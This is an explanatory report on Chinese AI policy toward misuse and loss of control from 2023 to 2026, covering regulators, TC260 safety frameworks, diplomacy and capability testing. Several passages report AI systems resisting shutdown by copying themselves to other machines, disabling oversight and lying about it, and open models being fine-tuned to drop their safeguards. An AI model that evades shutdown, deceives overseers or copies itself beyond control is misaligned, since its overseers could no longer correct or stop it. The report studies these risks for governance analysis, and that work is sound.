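# How the Chinese government has treated the risks of AI misuse and loss of control, 2023–2026

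## How China makes AI policy, and what the two risks are

Since 2023 the Chinese government has addressed two risks from the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One is that people will use them to cause mass harm, and the other is that they will escape human control. Officials have raised both risks in speeches, Party decisions, technical frameworks and talks with other governments, and to a lesser extent in binding rules for developers. Over the same period, the state has pushed to develop AI rapidly and spread its use across the economy.

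China is the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, and its companies publish many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The standards Beijing sets for these companies therefore affect users abroad. But many of the strongest Chinese statements on AI risk are not binding, and telling which ones are requires some knowledge of the country's institutions and document types.

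### The two risks

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chinese-led bodies sometimes use a broader definition. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by a group under Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also counts leading models in specialised fields, and the robots and AI agents built on such models. (An AI agent plans and carries out tasks using tools, with little step-by-step instruction.) The group set no threshold for model size or training compute, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances.

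Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Criminals already use AI models to search companies' software for flaws and write code to exploit them. They can also buy ready-made AI tools on underground marketplaces, which lowers the skill an attack requires, according to a press release that the news agency AAP carried for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

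Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer reliably correct or stop it. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might respond to a shutdown attempt by copying itself to machines the engineers cannot reach and continuing to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It identifies three conditions that must all be present: the system is able to undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and its deployment gives it the access to do so.

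Researchers have produced some elements of loss of control in the laboratory. Models that testers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what the researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. Experts disagree about how much such results indicate about future risk. In February 2026, the report said that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern".

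A result of this kind is a danger finding, meaning a test result or incident that reveals a hazardous capability or behaviour without having caused mass harm. The term is wider than "AI incident", which the World Internet Conference group limits to events that lead to consequences such as injury, damage to infrastructure or loss of property. A model that copies itself in a laboratory would not count as an AI incident under that definition. The group lists misuse among the risks that have already done real damage. It recommends forward-looking assessment for risks whose triggers are still poorly understood, including loss of control. Its members wrote as scholars and do not speak for the Chinese state.

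### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". English-speaking AI researchers tend to use "safety" for accidents and dangerous systems, and "security" for attackers and threats to the state. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that *anquan* can refer to extreme risks, to the cybersecurity of models, or to control over politically sensitive content. For years, Party leaders said that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Sheehan concluded from the context that they mostly had in mind national security and sovereign control over AI, rather than whether the systems themselves would behave safely.

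The same two Chinese characters can mean "security" or "safety". They appear twice in the title of a draft national standard for generative AI. The English version by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is called *Cybersecurity Technology* and translates them once as "security" and once as "safety", in the words "Basic Safety Requirements". According to CSET, the draft deals mainly with content the Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The safety benchmark for large models that Chinese authorities began to build in 2026 also covers risks other than misuse and loss of control. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among its concerns.

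Some critics think the difference is more than a matter of translation. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". That may well be right about censorship, but one has to read the passage around the word to tell whether a given text also deals with weapons or runaway systems. When officials list AI *anquan* next to food safety and disaster relief, as they did in a 2024 Party decision, they probably mean physical danger to the public, whereas they probably mean something else when the word appears next to online content.

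### Who does what

Real political power lies with the Communist Party. At the top are General Secretary Xi Jinping, the Politburo of about two dozen leaders and its smaller Standing Committee. Party commissions on subjects such as cyberspace and science direct the ministries. This description, and much of what follows, comes from Sheehan's mid-2026 map of the bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Sheehan warns that outsiders partly have to guess at the internal politics.

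The top leaders approve policy but seldom write technical requirements. They signal what they want, for instance at study sessions where experts brief the Politburo. Analysts compare the published summary of each session with earlier ones, phrase by phrase. After a session in April 2025, the newsletter AI Safety in China interpreted new wording on AI risk as a possible sign of new standards or regulations.

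The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including AI Plus, the August 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy and society. It also plans which bills go to the legislature, the National People's Congress. The Congress's Standing Committee passes most laws and can dismiss ministers. At a session on 6 November 2026, the committee adopted several laws and removed the industry minister, Li Lecheng, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

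Almost all AI rules come from the level below. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and it leads in writing and enforcing the binding rules. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. For most of the past five years the CAC has focused on what it calls "content security", the political risk in what a model produces. Since about 2024, according to Sheehan, it and the bodies under it have also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the practical risks of agents.

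One of those bodies, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), drafts technical standards and publishes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework's third edition came out in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Sheehan expects TC260's new working group on AI safety and security, WG9, to become central to how the Chinese state handles frontier risks.

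The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy between ministries. The leadership apparently gave it this task after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed how far China had fallen behind. The leadership never announced the decision, and it is unclear from outside how well the coordination works. The NDRC's main job is promoting economic growth, and it runs AI Plus as well as reconciling the ministries' views on AI.

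The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them. Two other ministries have narrower roles. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities, which gives it a direct interest in misuse. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates.

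State-linked research institutes also influence AI policy, but they have no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to MIIT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have government backing, and many of the advisers come from Tsinghua University. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership. Several of the institutes also test models, sometimes for outputs that harm China's image and sometimes for help with dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is not always clear.

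### Which texts bind

Chinese official texts on AI range from laws to speeches. The table ranks them by legal force, strongest first.

| Type of text | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; overrides everything below |
| Regulation | State Council | Binding nationwide |
| Departmental measures | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Binding on the services they cover |
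| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirements |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a binding rule relies on it |
| Guideline | Ministries, TC260 | Advice on practice |
| Framework | TC260 | Advice on risks and countermeasures |
| Speech | Party and state leaders | None |

Strictly speaking, only the State Council issues "regulations", though English-language writers often use the word for every binding text. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI are departmental measures. The distinction between mandatory and recommended standards is also not strict in practice. The CAC must assess and register a public generative AI service before it can launch, a procedure known as filing. A company that ignores the recommended tests may find it hard to get through.

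In early November 2026 China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, promised faster work on a comprehensive one, together with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The State Council had made much the same promise in its legislative plan for 2026, which gives the law's purpose as the "healthy development" of AI, in the National Law Review's translation.

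A policy statement can have political weight without legal force. A speech by Xi creates no legal duty for developers, but officials in every ministry will adjust their work to it. Officials must also carry out State Council programmes such as AI Plus, though these are not rules that a company can break.

The labelling of AI-generated content shows how an idea moves up the ranking. TC260 recommended labelling rules in the first edition of its framework, in September 2024. Four months later it released a draft map of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. Departmental measures now require labelling, and a mandatory standard specifies how to do it. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, about a year after the framework came out. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported that October that standards on labelling were final and in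 effect. The authorities stepped up enforcement in 2026, according to *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026).

A year is fast, but labelling had two advantages. The CAC had already required labels on some synthetic media in its 2022 deepfake rules, and labelling serves the old priority of controlling information, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found was a central goal of all three of China's early sets of rules on algorithms and AI. A standard on weapons knowledge or runaway agents would have neither advantage. It might still follow the same route, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) raises the possibility that TC260's frameworks will in time become mandatory standards. When that paper appeared in November 2025, catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy only through non-binding documents.

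### Development and security

Chinese officials seldom discuss the risks of AI without mentioning growth. Their standard phrase is to coordinate "development and security", where "security" is again *anquan*. The Chinese name of the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes also puts development before safety, but its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, reverses the order.

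The formula can be read as a call for balance, in which neither aim overrides the other. It can also be read more strictly, in light of an old Party saying that Chinese scholars and policy advisers like to invoke, which Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On this stricter reading, falling further behind the United States is itself a security failure, and a safety rule that slows Chinese laboratories harms security as well as costing money. Rebecca Arcesati, in *Chinese Assessments of AI*, describes the two aims as both reinforcing and competing with each other, which seems the fairest summary of how officials use them.

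The government has kept the formula but shifted the balance between development and risk. From 2017 to early 2020 it invested heavily and regulated minimally, a period the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". It then cracked down on technology companies, until the shock of ChatGPT led the leadership to reconsider how tightly to control them. In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

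Officials can attach this formula to almost any policy, so a reader learns very little from finding it in a text. Three tests are more useful for judging the documents and events of these years.

To pass this test, a text must name the risk. It can do so by mentioning CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or other deliberate mass harm, or systems that people can no longer correct or stop. A general call for AI *anquan* is not enough.

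The ranking above largely shows whether anyone is obliged to act, but it also matters who is obliged. An order to ministries to study a danger is much weaker than an order to developers to test for it before release.

The hardest test to pass is whether anyone has delayed a release or a training run because of either risk. Filing can hold up a chatbot over its answers on Chinese politics, but that delay has no bearing on biological weapons. A company or regulator may keep a delay private, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none occurred.

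## 2023 and 2024: from speeches about human control to the first safety framework

In July 2023, fourteen months before China had an AI safety framework, its ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people had to be able to halt the technology. In October, Xi Jinping included human control in a Chinese diplomatic initiative, and in November China signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI with 27 other countries and the European Union. TC260 then began writing the same concerns into technical documents for developers, where it is easier to check whether anyone is required to act on them.

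### Diplomatic statements in 2023

Two experts briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023: Zeng Yi, who later co-led the World Internet Conference report on frontier AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US developer Anthropic. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the meeting that humankind needed the ability "to press the pause button at critical moments", according to the official English record, the Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Another English version, Zhang's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), has the stronger "stop button". Zhang did not explain in either version who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment.

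Zhang compared AI to a wild horse that might run away from people, and said that "risks beyond human control" must not occur. On misuse, he singled out terrorists and extremists. He also said leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies that could do serious damage. Taken literally, this meant not building some systems at all, which is more than TC260 asked of companies a year later. But the speech was not binding, and Zhang closed by promising to "continue to prioritize development".

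Other delegates had similar worries. Mozambique's representative said that some models already exceeded their creators' understanding and control, and proposed a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged. The US representative, who spoke directly after Zhang, covered misinformation, bias, malicious cyber operations and military AI but, unlike Zhang, did not raise the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems.

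Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, called it the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance in *AI Safety in China #4*. The official English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), states that "R&D entities" should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also calls on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups.

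These are two sentences in a document largely about relations between states. It supports an equal right for all countries to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, a complaint Zhang had also made in July. Five days after the announcement, the ambassador sent the letter *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Zhang, 2023), asking the UN to circulate the text as a General Assembly document. The initiative created no obligation for any country or company.

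The Initiative did influence what TC260 wrote next. At the committee's standards week in early November, Gao Lin, who headed the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed using the Initiative to guide the development of standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. When TC260 published its safety framework ten months later, it stated that the framework's purpose was to implement the Initiative.

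On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is more specific than the Initiative. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also said that the developers of such models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but included no means of enforcing it.

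The Initiative does not mention catastrophic harm or biotechnology, so the declaration is better evidence of what Beijing was willing to accept in a joint text than of what Chinese officials would have written themselves. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who spoke for China, kept close to the Initiative, calling for testing based on risk levels and saying that AI must always remain under human control, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). The hosts were also cautious about China. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions among like-minded countries, according to Fortune (2023).

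### A sentence about long-term risks

A week before Xi announced the Initiative, TC260 released its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The document supports the 2023 departmental measures on generative AI, and companies use it for the safety assessment they submit when filing. The draft covered content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, but not loss of control or weapons. Concordia AI thought at the time that officials could later apply the same kind of testing to frontier risks if they saw a need.

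The final version of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which developers have to work with, came out on 29 February 2024 with a new sentence covering both loss of control and misuse. Under it, providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They must be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the danger that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

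The word "shall" in this sentence suggests a duty, since the document uses "should" for recommendations. But the sentence is in chapter 4, on general provisions, and the assessment that companies must carry out covers only chapters 5 to 8. The tests in those chapters relate to a list of 31 risks in an appendix, from inciting subversion to copyright infringement, which does not include deception or self-replication. The list also omits biological and chemical weapons, although a tester could perhaps fit some dangerous instructions under the promotion of terrorism or the catch-all entry for illegal content.

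The requirements are detailed for the risks on the list. A company needs a bank of at least 10,000 keywords and another of 2,000 test questions. It draws 1,000 of those questions at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 questions from a separate bank of questions it ought to refuse. The requirements set no questions, sample or pass mark for self-replication, so a company that had never looked into it could still report that it fully complied.

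The October draft had told companies to assess every provision. When TC260 added the sentence on long-term risks, it also dropped the chapter containing it from the assessment, so companies did not have to report on it. There is no evidence that the committee narrowed the assessment to exclude this sentence, and general provisions are hard to score in any case.

Later in 2024 TC260 circulated a draft national standard, which CSET's translators say it based on the February document. This more authoritative version omitted the sentence on long-term risks, which had been TC260's first reference to deceptive and self-replicating AI. TC260 may have dropped the sentence because a national standard needs requirements an inspector can verify, and an instruction to "pay close attention" cannot be verified.

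### The Party's resolution of July 2024

The political leadership had so far been vague at home about AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #12* (2024) noted no strong signal on the subject from the legislature's annual session in March 2024, which concentrated on applying AI across the economy. The Party's Central Committee gave that signal in July, at the third plenary session of its five-year term, when its resolution on reform included a commitment to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

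The phrase appears near food safety and disaster relief, so it probably refers to physical danger to the public. The committee did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrollable systems in it, set no deadline and gave developers no instructions. Still, a Central Committee resolution sets out the leadership's expectations for every ministry, which neither the speech in New York nor the declaration in Britain could do. Officials who wanted to work on AI risk could now cite a Party mandate.

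### Framework 1.0 and its list of risks

TC260 released the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, at a forum in Guangzhou during the national Cybersecurity Week. The committee described it as technical guidance for a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" AI ecosystem, China Daily reported. The CAC orchestrated the release and TC260 gathered input from companies and researchers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The lawyer Dehao Zhang wrote in *China* that the framework was neither a binding law or regulation nor a national standard.

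The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) opens with principles. It lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" near the top, directly before a line that makes preventing risks the "starting point and ultimate goal". TC260 did not explain which prevails when they conflict. Four working principles follow: to be inclusive and prudent, to adjust measures quickly as risks change, to combine technical and managerial controls, and to cooperate internationally. The first allows innovation by default but promises timely action against anything that threatens national security, the public interest or individual rights. In *Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach*, the Chinese commentator Ma (2024) linked the framework to a consensus that "the stagnation of development is the biggest insecurity", which resembles the old Party saying about development and security.

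The main part of the framework is a list of 26 risks, which TC260 divided into two groups of 13. The first group contains risks inherent in the technology, which come from models and algorithms (for example, unexplainable decisions and hallucinations), training data, or surrounding systems such as computing infrastructure and the chip supply chain. The second group contains risks from the use of AI, which arise in cyberspace and the physical world or affect people's thinking and ethics.

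TC260 did not rank the 26 risks by severity, so its catalogue would not help a company with limited staff decide where to start. It lists an AI takeover of power from humans as one entry and a recommendation algorithm that keeps showing people what they already like as another. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems into four levels of risk with different rules for each, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out.

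### An AI that seizes control

Loss of control is the last of the 26 risks, under the heading "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 described it in one sentence with five elements. An AI system first acquires outside resources on its own, which could mean computing power, money or online accounts. It then replicates itself, and if the copies are on machines its operators do not manage, switching off the original would no longer end the problem. Next it becomes self-aware, then seeks "external power", presumably influence over people, institutions or other systems, and finally attempts to "seize control from humans".

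TC260 did not claim that each step causes the next, though the order makes sense, since resources give the copies somewhere to run and many copies are harder to stop than one. Self-awareness fits the sequence poorly. A system could gather resources and evade shutdown because doing so helped it finish a task, without being aware of itself. Officials who waited for signs of self-awareness before worrying might therefore miss this behaviour.

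TC260's February document had listed deception, self-modification and self-replication, but of these the sentence includes only self-replication. Omitting deception is a serious gap, because a system that could deceive its testers might pass every evaluation the framework recommends. TC260 also did not address why a system would start to act in this way or what access it would need, two of the three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* later set out.

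The Chinese terminology was also unsettled. Elsewhere, the framework lists "loss of control" alongside poor performance and service interruptions, as an ordinary malfunction that improper use or an outside attack might cause in a self-driving car or a power grid. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) still found no established definition of the term for AI in the Chinese literature.

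### Weapons and cyberattacks

The passages on misuse are more concrete. TC260 warned that AI could pose serious risks by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, make, obtain or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or missiles. The list does not include radiological weapons, the "R" in CBRN. Western developers test for the same risk, that a model might give an untrained person help that until now only a specialist could give. TC260 put cyber weapons in the same entry and gave the example of automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets.

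A separate entry on cyberattacks covers password cracking, malicious code, phishing, network scanning and manipulating people into giving away access. TC260 argued that AI both lowers the skill an attack requires and makes defence harder. Unlike the loss-of-control scenario, these risks did not depend on future technology, and the entry's heading does not include the words "in the future".

### Matching the measures to the risks

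In an October 2025 analysis, the Carnegie Endowment calls the pairing of specific risks with technical countermeasures the core of the framework. TC260 listed the pairs in a closing table, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025) reproduces in the committee's own English. The pairs for misuse and loss of control are as follows.

| Risk | Technical measures TC260 assigned to it |
|---|---|
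| Use of AI for cyberattacks | Protect models from interference and tampering while they run, so that outputs stay reliable |
| Misuse of dual-use technology, including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Limit services to their intended purpose and remove features that people might abuse; trace end use to prevent the making of weapons of mass destruction |
| AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | Equip AI systems in key sectors with effective emergency management and control measures |

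The measure for cyberattacks does not fit the risk. It protects a model from attackers, but the risk is that attackers will use an intact model, for example by asking it to write malicious code. The measures for dual-use technology would be more relevant, since a provider could restrict the features that help with hacking, but the table lists those measures under crime and dual-use technology, not under cyberattacks.

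The framework's measures on weapons are better. TC260 also recommended in its passage on data that developers exclude sensitive information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. This limits what the model learns, whereas limits on a service and tracing of its end use depend on a provider who can see and restrict what customers do. An open-weight model may have no such provider, because people can run it on their own machines. TC260 nonetheless encouraged open-source release in the same framework, as a way to strengthen the supply chain.

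Chinese researchers had already shown how weak the safeguards on open models could be. In a 2023 study that Concordia AI summarised, a team from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara retrained several open models, including two Chinese ones, InternLM and Baichuan2, on 100 malicious examples. After one hour on a single graphics processor, the models produced harmful content and remained useful for other tasks. Leaving weapons data out of training should be harder to undo, since the attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, but the framework contains no test of whether a developer has left out enough.

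The gap between the risk and the measure is widest for loss of control. The risk depends on what a system can do, but the measure covers only systems used in government, critical infrastructure, or areas that affect public safety and health. It does not cover developers' laboratories, where self-replication might well appear first. Emergency measures also begin only after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent in a power company copied itself to servers abroad, the company's emergency plan might protect the grid but would do nothing about the copies.

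The measure does little about the individual elements of the scenario. Preventing a system from acquiring resources would require limits on its permissions, accounts and spending. To guard against self-replication, a developer would want to secure the model's weights and monitor outgoing traffic, and could test before release whether the model can copy itself. TC260 paired none of these safeguards with the scenario. For self-awareness and power-seeking, it named no test and no threshold at which a developer should stop.

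Other parts of the framework are more useful. Developers should run regular safety tests, simulate conditions in an isolated "sandbox" and be able to return to an earlier version of a product. They should also find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", methods that make a model act on intended values. Users in key sectors should keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to switch to manual methods after an accident. But these are general guidelines, and the table does not connect them to uncontrollable AI. TC260 listed explainability research as a response to faults in models and the sharing of incident reports as a response to faults in systems, although both would help detect a model that had begun to evade its operators.

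The classification is part of the problem. TC260 put loss of control among the ethical risks of using AI, beside discrimination and changes in attitudes to work and family. Most researchers look for the cause in the model itself, in goals it acquired during training. The table led to emergency plans for users in important sectors, but it might have led to measures for developers if TC260 had listed loss of control as an inherent risk.

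The framework's registration proposal came closest to frontier regulation. TC260 wanted AI systems to be registered if their computing and reasoning capacities passed "a certain threshold" or if certain industries used them, and it wanted these systems to have safety protection from design to maintenance. The September 2024 framework did not specify the threshold, so developers could not tell whether their models passed it. DLA Piper noted that the proposal could also loosen the rules. Current practice required an assessment of every system, and systems below the threshold might no longer need one. The second edition of the framework, a year later, made substantial changes.

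### Foreign ideas and Chinese additions

Many of the ideas about loss of control in these documents were already circulating internationally, and Chinese scientists were taking part in the discussion. In October 2023 a group of Chinese and Western researchers met at Ditchley Park in England. The conveners included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. The group warned that terrorists could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, and of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". That same month, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi co-wrote an article on similar dangers with 20 others. Xue and Gao also sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, so the arguments could reach officials directly.

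Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) published a later version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in the journal *Science* in May 2024, the month Chinese and US officials held talks on AI in Geneva. They warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Tsinghua University published a full Chinese translation. A September 2023 survey of AI agents by Fudan University researchers, which Concordia AI also summarised, is even closer to TC260's wording. The researchers thought that agents more intelligent than humans might "attempt to seize control of the world" if they developed ambitions.

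The overlap in time, vocabulary and people makes foreign and joint debate the most likely main source for the scenario in TC260's sentence, though it doesn't prove the connection. The committee had already worried in 2019 that greater autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. Registration probably came from the same debate, since the scientists at Ditchley Park had asked governments to require it for models above a certain level of capability.

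TC260 left the scientists' more demanding proposals out of Framework 1.0. The scientists wanted independent audits of model safety and clear red lines, with the termination of any system that crossed them. They also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. The framework also omits the idea that AI may threaten human existence, which the Ditchley Park group had stated.

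Other parts of the framework reflect specifically Chinese concerns. TC260 counted foreign export restrictions on chips and software as an AI safety risk because they could interrupt supply. It also included "cognitive warfare" (the use of AI to shape public opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs) and threats to "ideological security". The framework lists these risks alongside runaway AI and appears to give them equal weight.

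For the first time in China, a committee under the main internet regulator had included uncontrollable AI and weapons misuse in a general plan for governing the technology. It gave each risk a countermeasure, though the countermeasures were poorly matched to the risks. The plan cited no experiments or incidents, which suggests that expert argument and diplomacy, rather than evidence of danger, had persuaded officials to name these risks. Chinese laboratories were only starting to produce evidence of their own. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports that they published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months before May 2024, including early work on testing language models for power-seeking and for misuse in biology and chemistry.

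## Late 2024 and 2025: Chinese laboratories test for dangerous capabilities

In September 2024 TC260 described self-replication as something an AI system might do in the future. Three months later, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two existing models could already replicate themselves. Over the following year a state-backed laboratory, a research institute under the industry ministry and the US government all tested Chinese models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. Chinese policy documents from this period address some of the same dangers, but there is little sign that they do so because of the test results.

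### Two studies at Fudan University

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of whether two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), could replicate themselves. Both ranked well below the best commercial systems of the time. Because a language model on its own only produces text, the researchers connected each one to software that let it operate a computer and prompted it to plan several steps ahead. They then told it to replicate itself and left it alone. A trial was a success if a second copy was running at the end, could do what the original did and did not depend on the original to keep going.

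Qwen succeeded in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five. Neither model refused in any trial, which suggested to the researchers that the developers had not trained them to decline such a request. One clean success is enough to show that a model can do the task, but ten trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Llama's score is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 80 per cent.

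The researchers also reported that a system survived a shutdown by leaving a copy of itself behind, and that copies made further copies in a chain. People had set the system up to copy itself at shutdown and had told it to pass the instruction on, so these results were less alarming than they sound. Some trials failed because the system made basic mistakes. In one, it shut itself down by closing the process that was running its own model.

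In March 2025 the team extended the test to 32 models, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion parameters, again with ten trials for each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of the 32 could replicate themselves. The smallest of these had about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. It also rose with general ability, and no model below a certain score on a public benchmark succeeded.

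The finding most relevant to loss of control came from a different scenario. Pan and colleagues reported that a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another machine, although nobody had explicitly told it to. They did not state in their summary of the results how often this happened.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had run similar tests on stronger models, which could complete only a few of the steps. The Fudan team suspected that the difference came from the software around the models, which the companies had not described in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. In the 2025 paper the team called its own software generic, with "no special designs for dangerous capabilities". On the project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the same researchers describe it as optimised "to maximally elicit the capability".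 The second description better fits the gap between their results and the companies'. Optimising the software this way is a reasonable way to look for the worst case, but it shows less about how the models behave in ordinary use.

### Whether to call it self-replication

The Fudan systems mostly copied themselves because someone told them to, on equipment the researchers provided, whereas "self-replication" suggests something that spreads by its own efforts, as a virus does. In the ten-trial runs of 2024, the copy ran on the same isolated machine as the original. A system loose on the internet would have to find computers, pay for them or break into them, and stay hidden from people trying to remove it. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without anyone losing control of the world's computers, partly because defenders can study them and fix the security flaws they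 exploit.

The choice of models also made the task easier. The open-weight models' files were already on the researchers' machines, whereas a proprietary model would first have to obtain weights that its developer guards. Pan and colleagues had a good reason to use open-weight models, because a copied agent that still relied on OpenAI's servers would stop working if OpenAI switched them off, and so would not be a separate copy. But the choice means that their results do not transfer to the best proprietary systems.

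Unlike a computer virus, which repeats what its author wrote, the Fudan systems revised their plans when something failed, sometimes over more than 30 steps. This ability makes an agent harder to stop than a fixed program.

Whether the systems crossed a "red line" depends on the definition. OpenAI had listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, and a one-sentence order is arguably minimal. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and other scientists had proposed a stricter wording, that no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the copying but did not assist with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ability, tendency and access as the three conditions for loss of control. The main experiments tested only ability, because the researchers supplied the access and told the systems to copy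 themselves instead of testing whether they would do so unprompted.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's warning lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. In its *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI called it China's first comprehensive framework of this kind. The framework grew out of the "45-degree law" that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had presented a year earlier. According to this "law", safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

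The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome. To judge a scenario, assessors look at where the model is used, who or what the threat comes from, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

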